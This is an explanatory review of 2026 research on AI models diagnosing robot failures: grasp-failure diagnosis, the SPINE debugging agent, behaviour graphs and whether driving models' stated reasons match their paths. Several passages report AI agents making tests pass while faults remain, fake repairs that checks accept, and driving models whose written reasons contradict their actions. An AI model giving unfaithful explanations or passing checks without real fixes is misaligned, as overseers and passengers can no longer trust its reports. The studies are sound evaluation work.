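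Both Cosmos models kept refusing to diagnose grasp failures in every arrangement, which seems sensible given how little the pictures show. But Cosmos3-Nano also refused most detection failures, where the pictures usually do show the cause. Cosmos-Reason2 did better with the refusal option at the top, refusing every grasp failure and at most a quarter of the detection failures. With the option at the bottom, it refused about nine in ten detection failures too, so an operator couldn't rely on its refusals to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

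The models' stated confidence didn't help either. Qwen2.5-VL gave a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every grasp failure, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100, even when its answer was "cannot be determined".

The difficulty seems to be getting facts out of pictures. When the researchers described the relevant fact in a sentence, the models they tried matched it to the right cause at least 90% of the time. When they asked two models to explain detection failures in their own words, 8% of Pixtral's answers were right and none of Cosmos3-Nano's were. When the object was mostly hidden, Pixtral gave the gripper's position as the cause, and Cosmos3-Nano described a hidden milk carton as standing on the table. Neither model mentioned the dim light.

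### Ten lines of force data

Pathak and Krishna next wrote out the force data for the grasp failures as ten lines of text, including the peak and average forces, the gripper's opening over time and the moment the slip began. This time the models had to name a cause. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 35. Guessing would have produced 14 correct answers.

| Model | Pictures | Force data as text | Both |
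|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11 | 10 | 18 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 11 | 16 | 17 |
| InternVL3 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| Pixtral | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 | 19 | 11 |

Four of the six models beat guessing from the text alone, but only by two to five answers, so none of these results is strong by itself. However, all four also gained at least five answers over their score from pictures, so some of what looked like poor reasoning came from missing data. Cosmos-Reason2, a model built for reasoning about the physical world, didn't benefit at all.

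Even the best model scored far below the classifier's 0.986. The comparison is a little unfair, because the classifier was trained on a large set of labelled drops by the same simulated arm and the models were not. Ten lines of text also leave out much of the original signal. Still, a company whose robot keeps dropping things might do better to stage some drops and train a small classifier than to ask a general model.

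### Act, ask or read another sensor

A robot that isn't sure why it dropped something can act on its best guess or ask a person. Pathak and Krishna work out which option has the lower penalty, counting one retry as 1. The right repair has a penalty of 1. A wrong repair has a penalty of 10, and the robot must then still make the right one, for a total of 11. A question has a penalty of 3 because it interrupts somebody. Pathak and Krishna assume that the person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% and names a wrong cause 5%.

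If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected cost of acting is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p.

A robot that asks pays 3 and then makes the right repair, falls back on its own diagnosis or makes a wrong repair, depending on the answer:

3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

The two are equal when 5 = 8.5p, or p ≈ 0.59. Below that, asking is cheaper.

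| Chance that the robot is right | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.0 | 5.4 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 | Act |

If the penalty for asking a question is C instead of 3, the threshold becomes (8 − C)/8.5. It rises to 0.82 when the penalty is 1 and falls to 0.24 when it is 6. When the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

The rule requires a value for p. The models' confidence barely predicts whether they are right, so Pathak and Krishna suggest estimating p by staging failures before the robot goes into service and measuring how often it diagnoses them correctly. They staged 25 failures of each kind. One model was right about 32% of the time on grasp failures, and at that accuracy the robot should ask if the cost of a question is below about 5.3.

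No model followed the rule. The researchers stated the penalty for asking a question in the prompt and raised it from 1 to 10, but Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked every time, while Llama asked in fewer than a third of cases even when the penalty was low. Asking helped the four models for which the paper reports the effect. They then chose the right repair 70–81% of the time, roughly as often as the person was right.

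The robot can also read its own force data, at an assumed penalty of 0.5. Qwen2.5-VL was right 31% of the time from pictures and 51% with the force data added, so by the same arithmetic the expected penalty is about 7.9 for acting straight away and 6.4 for reading the force data first. Asking a person has an expected penalty of 5.5 if the question itself counts as 3, and 8.5 if it counts as 6, so the force data become the better source when people's time is given more weight. With the 0.986 classifier, the robot's expected penalty would be only about 1.6, and it would hardly ever need to ask anyone about a dropped object.

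The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption about the person, who in the test was a script that knew the cause. Nobody has yet run the test with real people. A bystander watching a real drop would see roughly what the camera records, which shows little about weight, grip or friction. Suppose bystanders were right only 55% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 30%. The expected loss from asking would then be 8.5 − 1.5p. For the robot that was right 40% of the time, that is 7.9, compared with 7.0 for acting, so it should no longer ask. A bystander could, however, pick up the object and feel its weight.

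The script also made the task easier by using almost the same words as the list of causes. When it instead described what a bystander might notice, Qwen2.5-VL's final accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and Cosmos3-Nano's from 77% to 48%. The other two models in this trial lost much less accuracy. One model was told that only half of the object was visible and answered that the instruction had used a name the robot didn't recognize.

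### When no sensor holds the answer

Sometimes an argument can prove that a cause is missing from the data, but a classifier's failure to find it is not proof. In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) simulated two robot arms opening a locked door. One arm turns a key with a tool and the other pushes. The door opens only if the push exceeds a hidden threshold while the key is turned, and the key springs back when the arm lets go. The researchers took the cause of each failure from the simulator's record. They then tested one sensor at a time, measuring how often a classifier ranks two cases in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

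When the tool slipped out of the lock, the twisting force at the wrist holding the tool scored 0.972, the force at the pushing hand scored 0.519, and three cameras together scored 0.902. The gap between force data and images is therefore much smaller here than for Pathak and Krishna's dropped objects, perhaps because a slipping tool moves visibly in its socket.

Timing errors were harder to diagnose, because when the hand with the tool is late, the pushing hand meets the same resistance as it would from a stiff lock. A diagnosis based on the pushing hand alone would lead the robot to push harder, which would not open the door. The positions of both arms showed almost perfectly which hand had been late, but only while the delays followed a regular schedule.

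Suppose now that the tool hand was late and the push might also have been too weak. The push ended before the key turned, so the threshold never applied, and no reading from that attempt can show whether the push would have exceeded it. Bonin and colleagues calculated that the best possible score was exactly 0.5, and none of the robot's sensors did noticeably better.

The robot can still recover without being given the true cause. One method picked a single cause and corrected only for that. It opened the door within two tries in 211 of 386 blocked attempts. Another method checked whether the two hands had acted at the same time and made the matching correction. If that failed, it corrected both timing and force. It opened the door in 297 attempts, as many as a method that was given the true cause. Being given the cause saved time, with 289 successes on the first try compared with 200 for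 the method that checked timing.

Bonin and colleagues also asked the vision-language model Qwen3-VL which hand had been late. Its accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, depending on how they worded the question. But a simple classifier could identify the late hand from the numbers inside the network almost every time. The model had extracted the fact from the pictures but failed to use it in its answer, which is a different fault from describing a hidden milk carton as being in view.

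### Better scores on other questions

Other work from 2026 reports much better diagnosis, some of it on real robots. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro selected pictures and a text description of how the arm and gripper had moved. The model picked the right type of failure 73% of the time, compared with 57% without the data from the robot's body and 15% without pictures. It found the start of the failure to within half a second 71% of the time, but only 31% without the body data. In one recording, the gripper opened too early, at 13.7 seconds, but the spill wasn't visible until 16.4.

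This is consistent with the finding that images reveal little about why a robot dropped an object. People labelled these failures by looking at the video and the movement data, using types such as "wrong object" and "wrong placement". Such labels describe what the robot did wrong, which often can't be identified without a picture, but they don't distinguish a heavy object from a slippery one.

*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ARMOR, a model that works from pictures or video alone. It judges whether an attempt succeeded, explains why, and revises both answers over several rounds. On simulated failures made with Duan and colleagues' software, it judged 92% of outcomes correctly and its explanations scored 0.718 out of 1. On recordings from a real warehouse, the figures were 73% and 0.503. ARMOR is a version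 of Qwen2.5-VL with further training on failures. Qwen2.5-VL did very badly in Pathak and Krishna's tests, so this training can help a small model.

The explanation scores, though, measure how closely ARMOR's explanation matches a reference, as judged by another language model. For the warehouse recordings, the references came from a human annotator. In one reference, the suction gripper touched the object but the object stayed in the bin, which could happen because the seal leaked or the object was too heavy. ARMOR could match that reference perfectly without explaining why the suction failed. Qi and colleagues never test whether the video contains the reason, and they suggest adding force sensing in future.

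Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question in *RoboThink*, using some of the strongest current models. They added a small constant error to every movement command of a simulated arm, so the hand kept drifting to one side. An AI agent looked at pictures and a table comparing commanded and actual movements, and sent corrections to the program controlling the arm. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, success rose from 9% to 87%. A model that read only the table raised it to 78%.

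As in Pathak and Krishna, a model can diagnose a fault from the robot's own data if someone supplies the data as text. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can detect when the cause is missing from its data, because the table always contained the evidence and the prompt warned the agent of a possible constant error. The agent sometimes reported a drift when there was none, and the success rate without drift fell from 96% to 89%.

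In another trial, Zhang and colleagues applied a downward force whenever the arm held an object, much as a heavy object would. The agent raised the success rate from 41% to 59%. It only has to detect that the hand is lower than it should be and command the arm to push up, which works whether the object is heavy or the arm is weak. This correction wouldn't help with a slippery object, because the arm would rise as commanded and leave the object behind.

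## Two debugging trials: faulty robot arms and a failing learned controller

The AI agent that helped Zhang and colleagues' drifting arm compensated for the drift without removing it. Robot operators would usually rather fix the fault itself, which might be a wrong number in a settings file or a loose plug. In *SPINE*, Ham, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to find such faults on two real robots. Their approach needs parts that someone can inspect one at a time, which a controller made of one large neural network lacks. In *Behavior Graphs*, Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026) sort recordings of many attempts by such controllers and show where the failures are concentrated.

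### A profile of the working robot

The two robots in the SPINE trial, the DOBOT X-Trainer and the AgileX PiPER, each have two leader arms, two follower arms and three cameras. In teleoperation, a person moves the leader arms by hand and the follower arms copy them. One wrong setting or loose connector can stop the whole robot from starting, and the error message often comes from a part that is working properly.

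SPINE consists of a coding agent (a language model that can read and edit files and run commands), information about the robot, and a fixed procedure. The operator supplies the robot's manual and a copy of its software from when everything worked. SPINE compiles these into a profile that includes each camera's serial number, each arm's network address, the start-up commands and the tests the robot should pass. SPINE also has a playbook of physical checks for the operator, because the agent can't do physical tasks such as reconnecting a loose plug. It keeps a record of earlier faults and repairs.

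When the robot stops working, SPINE repeats four steps:

1. It runs the robot's normal teleoperation test and some further checks, and saves the errors.
2. Four helper agents, which can read files but not change them, examine the results. One reads the error messages in order, one compares the software with the profile, one checks which devices the computer can detect, and one judges whether a failed check matters for teleoperation.
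3. SPINE either edits the software or asks the operator for one physical action.
4. It runs the test again.

The third step moves from software to hardware. If the settings match the profile but the computer still can't detect a camera, the next check is the cable. SPINE records a case as resolved only when the live test passes. A fixed filter blocks dangerous commands, such as deleting whole folders, so safety doesn't depend on the language model refusing to run them.

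### A dead camera with the wrong serial number

Ham and colleagues planted faults in the robots while the operators waited outside. In all but one case they planted at least two, so that one could hide another. In software-only cases, every fault was in a file or setting, such as an outdated path. Hardware-only cases had faults such as unplugged cables, and hybrid cases combined both kinds.

In one hybrid case, the DOBOT's right wrist camera was broken, and the settings identified that camera by a serial number that no camera had. Either fault alone would leave the robot without a picture from that wrist. Under SPINE's procedure, the search would go roughly as follows. SPINE compares the settings with the profile, finds the wrong serial number and corrects it. An ordinary coding agent might stop here, having correctly explained why the software couldn't open the camera but without having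 found that the camera was broken. SPINE runs the test again, which fails, and the computer still detects no camera. That leaves the cable or the camera itself, so SPINE asks the operator to check them. If the operator fits a new camera, its serial number has to be entered in the settings, and the one in the profile is now out of date.

A robotics novice using SPINE fixed both faults in 17 minutes 24 seconds. A robotics graduate student with an ordinary coding agent took 23 minutes 44 seconds and fixed only one. A data-science student who had never worked with robots, also using an ordinary coding agent, fixed both in 12 minutes 51 seconds, so any single trial is weak evidence.

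### Twelve cases, very few operators

The trial covered seven cases on the DOBOT and five on the PiPER. Everyone used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the people without SPINE had the same reference materials as those with it.

| Robot and operator | Software-only faults fixed | Hardware-only | Hybrid | Total | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOBOT, novice with SPINE | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 14 of 14 | 13:47 |
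| DOBOT, expert with coding agent | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 11 of 14 | 15:25 |
| DOBOT, beginner with coding agent | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 10 of 14 | 18:05 |
| PiPER, SPINE | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 7:45 |
| PiPER, expert with coding agent | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 9 of 10 | 9:51 |

Each DOBOT row shows the results of one person who tried each case once, and the expert's results on the PiPER also come from one student. Ham and colleagues call for larger trials and trials with other language models before anyone draws general conclusions.

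SPINE's clearest advantage was finding the second software fault after the robot seemed to be working. The times are weaker evidence of an advantage, because the averages include trials that ended with faults still in place. In the hardware-only cases, where everyone fixed every fault, SPINE averaged 15:13 and the expert 15:04. On the PiPER, SPINE's lead comes entirely from one case, which took the expert 21:51 and SPINE 10:30. The expert was slightly faster across the other four.

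Operators also rated their stress from 1 to 7. With SPINE, the score was 1.0 in every trial, even after 19 minutes of checking cables, which means operators gave the most relaxed possible answer to all six questions. The DOBOT expert and beginner averaged 2.5 and 2.9. Ham and colleagues warn that low stress could also mean that operators rely on the agent too much and check its diagnoses less.

### A repaired robot can still have a fault

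Ham and colleagues made every software fault by changing a working copy, which gave SPINE an advantage that many investigations lack. Comparing the robot with its profile could therefore expose faults that no test had revealed.

*RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) tested AI agents that had no such copy. In one task, a simulated wheeled robot had two faults in its navigation code. One made it steer back towards its route ten times too weakly. The other was a missing line that should have slowed the robot while it turned. The robot failed 6 of 21 hidden test drives with only the weak steering, and 16 with both faults. It failed none with only the missing line, because it turned quickly enough anyway. Claude Opus 5.5 corrected only the steering, and the robot then passed every test even though the line was still missing.

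Opus got the robot through the tests in 49 of 50 tasks with two faults, but removed both faults in only 17. It could hardly be blamed for 18 of the 32 remaining faults, which were settings whose correct values the documentation didn't give. The instructions had also asked for minimal repairs. But speed limits and safety stops are there in case something else breaks, so passing a test without them doesn't show that the robot can do without them.

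Dan also hid the code and asked the agents to find the cause from measurements. Opus was right on 32 of the 44 tasks with one fault, but named both faults on only 10 of the 50 tasks with two. On the wheeled robot, it ruled out the missing line of code because the robot's top speed on a straight was normal. Another line capped the top speed, so the measurement would have been the same with or without the missing line.

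An agent can use a measurement properly only if it knows what the measurement would have been under each possible cause. When Opus could get these values from a simulator, it named the cause on every task that Dan analysed. When it had to predict the simulator's values itself, it did hardly better than with no predictions. The agents might also have found more pairs of faults if they had been told in the instructions that there could be two.

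Deliberately bad repairs can pass such tests too. In *RoboBugBench*, Tuzikov (2026) used real defects in Nav2, the navigation software, and checked repairs by driving a simulated robot. He wrote 11 fake repairs that hid a failure without fixing it, and the checks accepted all 11. One defect made the program divide by zero if a user set a certain value to zero. The fake repair accepted the user's new value and reported success, but ignored the value. The robot drove as it would have after a proper repair, so no check of its driving could distinguish the fake repair from a proper one. A stricter statistical comparison of the same runs caught 4 of the 11 fake repairs without rejecting any of five correct ones.

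### Noticing that the images have stopped

In all these tests, somebody had already noticed a problem. *ROS Help Desk* (Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana, 2025), tested on a simulated robot, looks for problems while the robot runs. One program reads the log messages for errors. Another checks the camera and laser data for missing frames, blank images and invalid readings, because a failing sensor may not produce an error message. A language model then explains the problem and suggests a repair.

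Users tell the system whether their level is beginner, intermediate or expert. When someone asks what one of the robot's programs does, the answer for beginners explains that a "node" is ROS's word for a running program. The answer for experts skips this and lists the topics the node uses. The three people who rated the system all use ROS daily, so there is no evidence yet that the answer for beginners helps them.

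Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana injected seven kinds of fault, including delayed laser readings, corrupted images and a crashed program. Their system, ROS Help Desk, detected all seven. ROSA, the older agent they built it on, identified two, even when they asked it directly about the data. ROS Help Desk's reports scored 97% for naming the right topic and 89% for naming the type of error, but only 18% for naming the true cause, a program the researchers had inserted to interfere with the messages.

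They didn't treat the 18% as a main result, because real robots rarely contain a program designed to break them. This is fair, but a loose cable would also cause missing images, and the detector would report it the same way. A search like SPINE's starts roughly from a report such as "No images are arriving from the camera."

### Incidents that nobody staged

Volvo Autonomous Solutions runs driverless trucks in mines. When one misbehaves, engineers have no list of planted faults to check their diagnosis against. They may start with gigabytes of recordings and a short ticket about an unexpected stop, and the reported time can be off by several minutes. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 12 past incidents that engineers had since fixed.

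Tickets sometimes include the reporter's own theory, and in early experiments a single agent tended to adopt it. The researchers therefore show the theory to only one of up to five agents. The others get a neutral description of the symptoms and a timeline of events, and each looks for the cause by a different method. An explanation that several agents reach separately ranks higher. However, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent engineers, because an error in the shared timeline could mislead them all.

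The team listed the faulty file among its top three suggestions in 10 of the 12 cases, and a single agent did so in 8. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the team and $0.94 for the single agent. In one case, the single agent followed the reporter's theory, which was wrong. In another, only the agent that had seen the theory produced a fully correct explanation, so discarding the theories would also have been a mistake.

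Two engineers then judged the explanations against the known repair. One accepted one of the top three explanations in nine cases, and the other in only four. In three cases the agents had found the right file, but neither engineer accepted an explanation. The engineers probably had room to disagree because a repair shows which code somebody changed but may not establish which chain of events made the truck stop.

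### From recordings to a graph

A learned controller can fail even when every cable is in place and every file is correct. The cause may be a situation missing from its training rather than a faulty line of code. A team can look for the cause in the controller's rollouts, but there are often hundreds of them, and watching them all takes a long time.

Bauer and colleagues turn the rollouts into a single diagram, a behaviour graph:

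1. At each moment, part of the controller's network converts the camera images and other readings into a list of numbers, which the rest of the network uses to choose a movement. The software saves this list. Two situations that the controller represents in a similar way have similar lists.
2. The software averages the lists over short stretches of time, called windows, to smooth out noise.
3. A method called UMAP shortens each list while keeping similar windows close together.
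4. A second method, K-means, sorts the windows from all the rollouts into K groups by assigning each one to the nearest of K centres. Each group counts as one behaviour. A larger K gives a more detailed graph.
5. Neighbouring windows from the same group merge, so a rollout that ran A, A, A, B, B, C becomes A, B, C.
6. The software draws each behaviour as a circle, adds circles for the start, success and failure, and connects them with arrows. The number on an arrow from u to v is the share of all departures from u that went to v: w(u→v) = count(u→v) / Σ count(u→v′), where the sum runs over every possible next step v′.
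7. A vision-language model looks at sample images from each group and writes a caption for it.

Nobody has to label the behaviours, but somebody does have to mark each rollout as a success or a failure.

Grouping by the controller's own numbers should reflect differences that affect the controller's behavior, but the evidence for this is mixed. Bauer and colleagues compared the groups with the moments when the gripper opened or closed, which roughly mark the boundaries between parts of a task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the controller's numbers averaged 0.226, compared with 0.132 for the robot's joint and gripper readings and 0.113 for a general image model. With UMAP, however, the controller's numbers scored lowest, at 0.160, compared with 0.182 for the readings and 0.169 for the image model. Bauer and colleagues still use the controller's numbers with UMAP because they find the resulting graphs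 the easiest to read.

### Reading a graph

One of their tasks was to put a toy pumpkin on a table, followed by a milk carton from a shelf. Suppose that the robot tried this 60 times and succeeded 36 times, and that the graph contained three behaviours. The numbers here are invented:

| Behaviour | Rollouts that include it | Share of those that succeeded | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the pumpkin | 60 | 60% | Grasp the carton (40), hover at the shelf (20) |
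| Hover at the shelf | 20 | 5% | Grasp the carton (5), failure (15) |
| Grasp the carton | 45 | 80% | Success (36), failure (9) |

In the drawing, a larger circle means more rollouts passed through it, and its colour runs from red for failure to green for success. The circle for hovering would be fairly small but almost pure red, because 19 of the 20 rollouts that include it failed. Those 19 make up most of the 24 failures. The operator can click on the circle to play the recordings from the moment the hovering began, and might notice that the carton was always at the left end of the shelf.

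Multiplying the numbers along a path of arrows can give a wrong estimate of how often the robot takes that path. For a robot that hovers, then grasps the carton and succeeds, the estimate is 1 × 20/60 × 5/20 × 36/45 ≈ 0.067, or about 4 rollouts in 60. In this example it happened once. The calculation assumes that a robot holding the carton has the same chance of success however it got there, but a robot that hovered first may have a poor grip. Bauer and colleagues also offer a version that keeps every route separate, which avoids the error but can need many more circles.

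The graph shows the hovering but doesn't explain it. The robot might never have practised with the carton on the left, the camera might have a poor view of that end of the shelf, or the arm might struggle to reach it. SPINE would keep testing possible causes until the robot worked. With a behaviour graph, the operator has to think of a cause and test it, for instance by recording more demonstrations and retraining the controller.

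Bauer and colleagues ran such tests on three real tasks, adding 30 demonstrations at a time. In the carton task, the original training had left out the leftmost position. Only demonstrations of that position raised the success rate, which is good evidence that the gap in the training caused many of the failures. In the second task, the robot had to put a bowl on a tray, and demonstrations with the bowl on the lower shelf helped. In the third, a long cooking task, adding demonstrations of any single step made no significant difference, so an operator who read the graph correctly would still have had no simple remedy to choose.

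### Eighteen people choose what to teach next

Bauer and colleagues asked 18 people to study 60 rollouts of each task and decide which demonstrations to record next. For the first two tasks, the researchers compared the graph with a video browser that played six rollouts at once and could separate successes from failures. For the third, participants could use either display, and 16 of the 18 chose the graph.

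Participants also reported less time pressure and effort with the graph than with videos. On a scale from 0 to 100, after adjustment for the task, the order and the participants' experience, perceived time pressure was 40.3% lower with the graph (38.7, compared with 64.8 for videos). Effort was 37.6% lower. The size of both reductions is uncertain, but both are clearly greater than zero. The ratings record people's impressions, so they don't show how many minutes the graph saved.

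The graph didn't lead to better decisions. Bauer and colleagues had already retrained the controller on every option, so they could measure how far each choice fell short of the best one. Choices made with the graph fell short by 0.9 percentage points more than choices made with videos, but the plausible range runs from 6.1 points less to 8.5 points more. So "comparable" means that the study found no difference, and the graph could still make decisions moderately worse. The cooking task added little to this comparison because none of its options clearly beat the others. People could also manage with the videos because each task had only 60 rollouts, and the graph might matter more with thousands.

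Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, summarise failures in the opposite order. A vision-language model first writes a probable cause for each failed attempt, and a language model then sorts the causes into categories. If the causes are right, a category such as "insufficient following distance" gives a developer much more information than a red circle. Another language model rated 76% of the causes as agreeing with those written by experts for simulated kitchen failures, and 57% for real ones.

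Sorting failures by the causes a model gives doesn't correct the causes it gets wrong. If the model attributes every drop of a heavy object to a weak grip, "weak grip" becomes a large category, and the team may spend a week recording better grasps when the real problem is the object's weight. A behaviour graph would place those drops in the red circle where lifting goes wrong, but the team would have to find the cause themselves, for example by weighing the object.

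## Driving models that state their reasons

Some vision-language-action models write down their reason before each movement, which would make it easier to find the cause behind a red circle in a behaviour graph. One such model is Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA. It takes in camera video, navigation instructions and the car's recent motion, and produces a sentence giving its reason and a path for the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) describes the sentences as a means of transparency and safety auditing. One example from NVIDIA is "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones."

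The network writes the sentence before it produces the path, so the sentence can affect the path. But the camera images can also affect the path directly, so the car might steer round the cones because of the images alone. The sentence would then describe the manoeuvre, accurately or not, without having influenced it. In a log, it would still look like an answer to a request such as NHTSA's to Waymo.

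Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, using Alpamayo and their own driving planner.

### Better driving without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually chose its action. Reasoning can be one without the other. Learning to write "the light is red" may teach a network to recognise red lights, which improves its driving even if the sentence never affects the path it chooses. A model might also write that a pedestrian is ahead when there is none and brake because of what it wrote, in which case its reasoning would be faithful but make the driving worse.

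Their first experiment used 200 driving scenes to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones. An annotator judged whether the two versions gave different reasons and whether each reason fitted the scene. Separately, the researchers measured which version's path was closer to the one the car actually took.

If better reasons had caused the better driving, the gains should have appeared mainly in scenes where the reasons improved. Steering did improve most reliably in those scenes, but the later version also tended to steer better where neither version's reason fitted the scene and where the earlier version had given the better reason. For speed, when the two versions' reasons were of similar quality, the gains were about the same whether or not the reasons fitted the scene.

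So training can improve the path without improving the sentence. The comparison can't rule out that the sentence had some influence, and some of the groups are small, since 200 scenes were split into six. A broader comparison, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models on questions about cause and effect in driving scenes. It also found almost no correlation between the models' accuracy on the questions and the accuracy of their paths.

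### Overwriting the stated manoeuvre

The direct way to test a stated reason is to keep the images, change the words and see whether the path follows. Foutter and colleagues define this precisely for a planner that reasons in three steps. It writes a description of the scene (z₁), then a justification (z₂), then a manoeuvre from a fixed list, such as "lane keeping" or "turn right" (z₃). If o is what the car observes, z is the whole text and a is the path, the planner works like this:

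p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) × p(a | z, o)

The last term contains both z and o, so the path can depend on the text, on the images or on both. Faithfulness in the strict sense requires the images to act only through the text. If someone overwrites the manoeuvre, then:

p(a | do(z₃ = turn right), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z₃ = turn right)

Here "do" means that a person sets the value by hand instead of letting the model produce it. The left side is the path after the value is set, with the images and earlier text left as they were. The right side depends only on the manoeuvre. If the two sides are equal, changing the manoeuvre to "turn right" makes a car that was going to keep its lane turn right, whatever the images show.

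This is too strict if taken literally, because a car needs its cameras to follow the kerb while it turns. In a workable version, the text would determine whether the car turns and the images would determine how. Scenes with no road on the right are also a problem. A good model should not follow the new instruction there, so not following it would reveal little about how the model normally uses its reasons.

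In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran the test on four existing models. They let each model write its reason, edited the text, fed it back and measured how far the new path was from the old one. Any change of wording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. The table gives the average shift in metres for the three models they tested on the same 349 driving events, including one called AutoVLA. For comparison, the last column gives the shift when the cameras were blanked.

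| Model | Text deleted | Manoeuvre rewritten | Manoeuvre negated | Decision copied from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 (earlier version) | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |

Removing AutoVLA's reasoning text affected the model more than any change to the text's meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to changes in meaning, but they moved its path only 14–19% as far as removing its camera input did. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is weakly coupled to the driving.

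That comparison may slightly understate how closely Alpamayo 1.5 follows its stated reasons. Blanking the cameras removes the whole road, while changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move the car by perhaps a metre even if the model follows the new text fully. The measure also records only how far the path moved, not whether it moved in the direction of the new text. An average of 0.64 metres could mean that the model followed the text fully in some scenes and not at all in others.

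As the 0.01 shows, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reason changed the path hardly any more than rewording it did. It seems that the reason usually agrees with what the model would have done from the images alone, and affects the path only when someone changes it to disagree.

Other tests of the same model have given conflicting results. When Chembu and colleagues replaced its reasoning with contradictory instructions, the path didn't change, but they tried this on only one scene. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, mention a simulator study called VLADriveBench, which found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning does affect its actions. So far, it seems most likely that the text influences the path somewhat and the images influence it much more, which would make the text unfaithful by the strict definition.

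### Five checks and a critic

Foutter and colleagues consider the overwrite test impractical as a training signal. They replace it with five checks on text and paths that the model has already produced. Each check tests whether one part of the output agrees with another. A trace consists of the scene description, justification, manoeuvre and path, and it counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks. The table gives the share of traces that passed on about 20,000 German driving scenes for two versions of their planner, one trained only to reduce the error in its path and the other trained to satisfy a critic as well.

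| Check | Trained on path error | Trained with the critic too |
|---|---|---|
| The scene description matches the camera image | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| The justification follows from the description | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| The manoeuvre follows from the justification | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| The path performs the manoeuvre | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| The path does what the justification describes | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| All five | 43.4% | 61.4% |

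The last check is useful because a manoeuvre label such as "lane keeping" covers many ways of driving. If the justification mentions slowing for a junction but the car speeds up in its lane, its path still counts as lane keeping, even though it contradicts the justification.

A faithful explanation must pass these checks. If the description produces the justification, the justification produces the manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre produces the path, then each should agree with the one before. But passing doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because two outputs can also agree when both come from the same source. On the driving events in the earlier table, AutoVLA's text specified a left or right manoeuvre 74 times, and its path went to that side 66 times. Yet when Manalu and colleagues negated the stated decision, the path moved an average of only 4 centimetres more than when they paraphrased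 it. The cameras and the navigation instruction presumably produced both the text and the path.

The critic, called Pinocchio, is a small vision-language model that estimates the probability that each pair of outputs agrees. Foutter and colleagues trained it on 40,000 labeled traces, some of which they had deliberately corrupted. The planner's training reward combined how close the path was to the recorded one, whether the text had the right format, and the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities. Because of the logarithm, one clear contradiction lowers this sum more than several mild doubts do. A probability of 0.9 lowers it by about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 lowers it by 2.3.

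Driving accuracy fell slightly, with the average distance from the recorded path rising from 4.17 to 4.32 metres, or about 4%. Training on path error alone had already raised the share of consistent traces from 27.7% to 43.4%, so better driving and more consistent reasoning are partly linked. A simpler reward, in which an off-the-shelf model compared the planner's reasoning with reference reasoning, raised the share to 57.5%, so most of the remaining gain didn't require Pinocchio. Pinocchio's advantage was in the two checks that compare the text with the path, which matter most if the worry is that the car does something other than what its text describes.

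All these percentages are based on judgements by another model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also supplied the labels for training Pinocchio. The planner may partly have learned to write what Gemini accepts. Foutter and colleagues tested Gemini against four people on 100 traces, and it agreed with the majority 87–95% of the time, depending on the check. This supports Gemini's judgements of ordinary traces, but gives less assurance about traces from a planner trained to satisfy a critic with Gemini's standards.

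### A cyclist who wasn't there

Ordinary driving is a poor test of whether a model's stated reasons match its driving, because on an empty road nearly any sensible reason fits nearly any sensible path. Foutter and colleagues therefore used Gemini to add hazards to 66 driving scenes from Germany, including fires, vehicles on the wrong side of the road and falling cyclists. Each hazard should have changed both the model's stated reason and its path.

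In one scene with an added cyclist, the planner trained on path error alone wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but planned to steer without braking. Both explanations would have falsely reassured a passenger. The planner trained with Pinocchio changed its justification and braked.

Across all the scenes, Gemini judged whether the reason responded properly to the hazard, whether the path did, and whether the two responses belonged together. The paper reports percentages, and these are the whole numbers that fit them:

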